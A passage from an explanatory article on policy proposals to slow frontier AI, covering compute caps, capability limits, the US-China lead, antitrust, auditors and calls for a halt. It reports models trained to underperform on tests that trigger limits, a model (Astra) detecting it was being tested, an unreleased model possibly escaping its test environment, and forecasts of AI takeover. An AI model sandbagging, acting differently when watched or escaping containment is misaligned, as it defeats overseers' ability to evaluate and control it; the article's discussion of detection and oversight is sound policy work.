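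Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. He wants to combine it with other measurements, so Kaplan's figures refute a limit based on perplexity alone, but not the whole proposal. Even a limit on perplexity alone might slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

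Kaplan, a scientist at Anthropic, would rather use several checks together, including capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a waiting period. Anthropic's chief executive also supports embedded auditors and a waiting period. OpenAI has not yet proposed a number for its first limit.

### Tying limits to safeguards or to computing

Amodei's final principle would let a government block the training or deployment of models that cross a capability threshold unless their safeguards have improved to match. This would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards. But someone has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and the science of measuring the models' risks is immature.

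AI Futures Project once worked through an example of what a rule of this kind might permit. In it, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and careful regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The rule might then let each of three leading companies create a risk of roughly 1% a month. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group invented its numbers to illustrate the method, but they show how far AI is from the safety of aircraft, which Amodei compared it to in June.

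In the summer, the group thought limits based on risk were the best system in principle. By December, Lifland preferred to cap the computing that companies spend on AI research, because auditors can check that more objectively. In one version of this idea, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Requiring publication would discourage companies from hiding other work in the safety research, since their rivals would also get the results.

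This proposal slows building by encouraging wider use. Companies would keep earning money from their existing models, and customers might get more access to them. A requirement to spend 100% on customers would amount to a pause. The companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data, since that data would help build the next model.

In the AI Futures simulation, capping a company's research computing at a tenth of its previous level would slow progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A cap wouldn't eliminate the overhang, however, because companies could quickly switch chips from serving customers to training models. AI Futures Project calls such chips "dry tinder" and expects the danger to be greater under a long international agreement, because more of them would accumulate. It has proposed that countries be able to destroy one another's computing if such an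 agreement collapses.

### If the United States slows down and China doesn't

President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay because he wanted to keep the US lead over China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering", and Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as coming from a Cold War playbook.

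Amodei accepts that the US lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down, so he wants to lengthen that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to AP, he puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most.

Others think the lead would shrink more slowly than that suggests, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow US companies through means such as distillation, theft, and copying methods they have already shown to work. If US companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on US research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Delaying releases might widen the real gap, because Chinese companies would have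 only older models to learn from.

AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It adds that US companies can't yet keep state hackers out, so China may soon steal any models the companies build by racing ahead. Slowing down and using the time to improve security could leave the United States further ahead.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead over China would feel large enough for the United States to slow down. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people how large the lead had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. China has consistently trailed on benchmarks, yet people keep finding new reasons to think it is about to win, such as its ambitions or resources. Some proposed ways of extending the lead, such as using AI to improve AI, would also bring on the danger that the lead is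 supposed to give people time to prevent.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years rather than one, so a slowdown by one country can't reduce the risk very much, and China has to take part. The US and Chinese governments have made a small start by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Antitrust law and verification

Companies could in theory slow down together without waiting for governments. But an agreement among competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, even if they all mean well. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, expected antitrust to be one of many difficulties. Amodei also said that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would largely avoid the problem, because each would be obeying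 a rule, not making a deal with its rivals.

Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where the frontier is. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a limit. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by retraining the model on the relevant tasks and searching the company's records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

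Embedded evaluators are the main answer to the verification problem because they can see how a company trains and uses a model long before outsiders could notice anything. METR researchers who studied Anthropic from August to October estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI.

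But evaluators depend on the company's cooperation. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Thezvi supports the arrangement but argues that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access Amodei promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Amodei's law would create a legal right of access, which could settle some of these disputes.

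The training delay lacks outside evidence, but it is a little easier to believe because Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus on 26 October, a month before Amodei's essay. As Tech Trenches points out, a company takes a legal risk if it lies to investors.

### Self-interest and new products

Tech Trenches trusts Anthropic's motives much less. The company's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of a product launch or a financial event, and the November essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The required tests, evaluators and waiting periods would also cost a small company trying to reach the frontier a larger share of its money than they would cost Anthropic.

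Tech Trenches also points to a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. Under it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei's public proposal the next month was much stronger. By then, an Anthropic policy lead had said the company would revise the draft's treatment of state laws, and Amodei now says states should be free to go further in most areas and companies should remain liable for harm. He names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit in his essay, so it is unclear which version Anthropic will work hardest to pass.

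Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not expect it to ruin the company, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to have outsiders check what it does, but it doesn't make a waiting period less useful, since the rule would restrict Anthropic too.

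The companies also kept launching products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI paused its largest training run for several weeks but then released Astra, even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Astra detected that it was being tested in around half of the tests.

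A company can release a finished model and still keep a promise to build the next one more slowly. The AI Futures Project would even require companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers. Astra is more troubling, because OpenAI didn't know whether the model was safe to use inside the company either.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes the opposite arrangement, in which research and investment continue at full speed and independent experts test each model before its general release. It compares this to the drug industry, where laboratories study dangerous compounds but sell only tested medicines. The comparison works for harm to customers, but an unreleased model, unlike a compound, could escape its test environment and break into another organization's systems, or help to design the next model.

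### Calls for a halt

Lifland thinks Amodei's measures are steps in the right direction but far too small. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China is determined to race anyway, he would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the two countries pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

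Support for a halt has spread beyond people who have long predicted disaster. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. This is one expert's forecast, and METR's finding of a twofold speed-up does not by itself imply anything so drastic.

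A halt would be hard to enforce, but AI depends on large numbers of advanced chips from a very specific supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this as a significant source of leverage but expresses doubt that governments will manage a halt. During a halt, people would keep the AI they already use, and Rodriguez argues that existing models alone could still transform science and medicine.

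Others think a halt would sacrifice too much. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower AI could mean slower progress on cures for disease. They aren't sure that even a milder slowdown would do more good than harm. With colleagues, they propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government prepare now by defining when automated research would become too dangerous. If AI crossed that line, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI.

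Amodei rejects a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely. Thezvi points out that the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if every country stopped, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause in that case. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he hasn't said what evidence would convince him.
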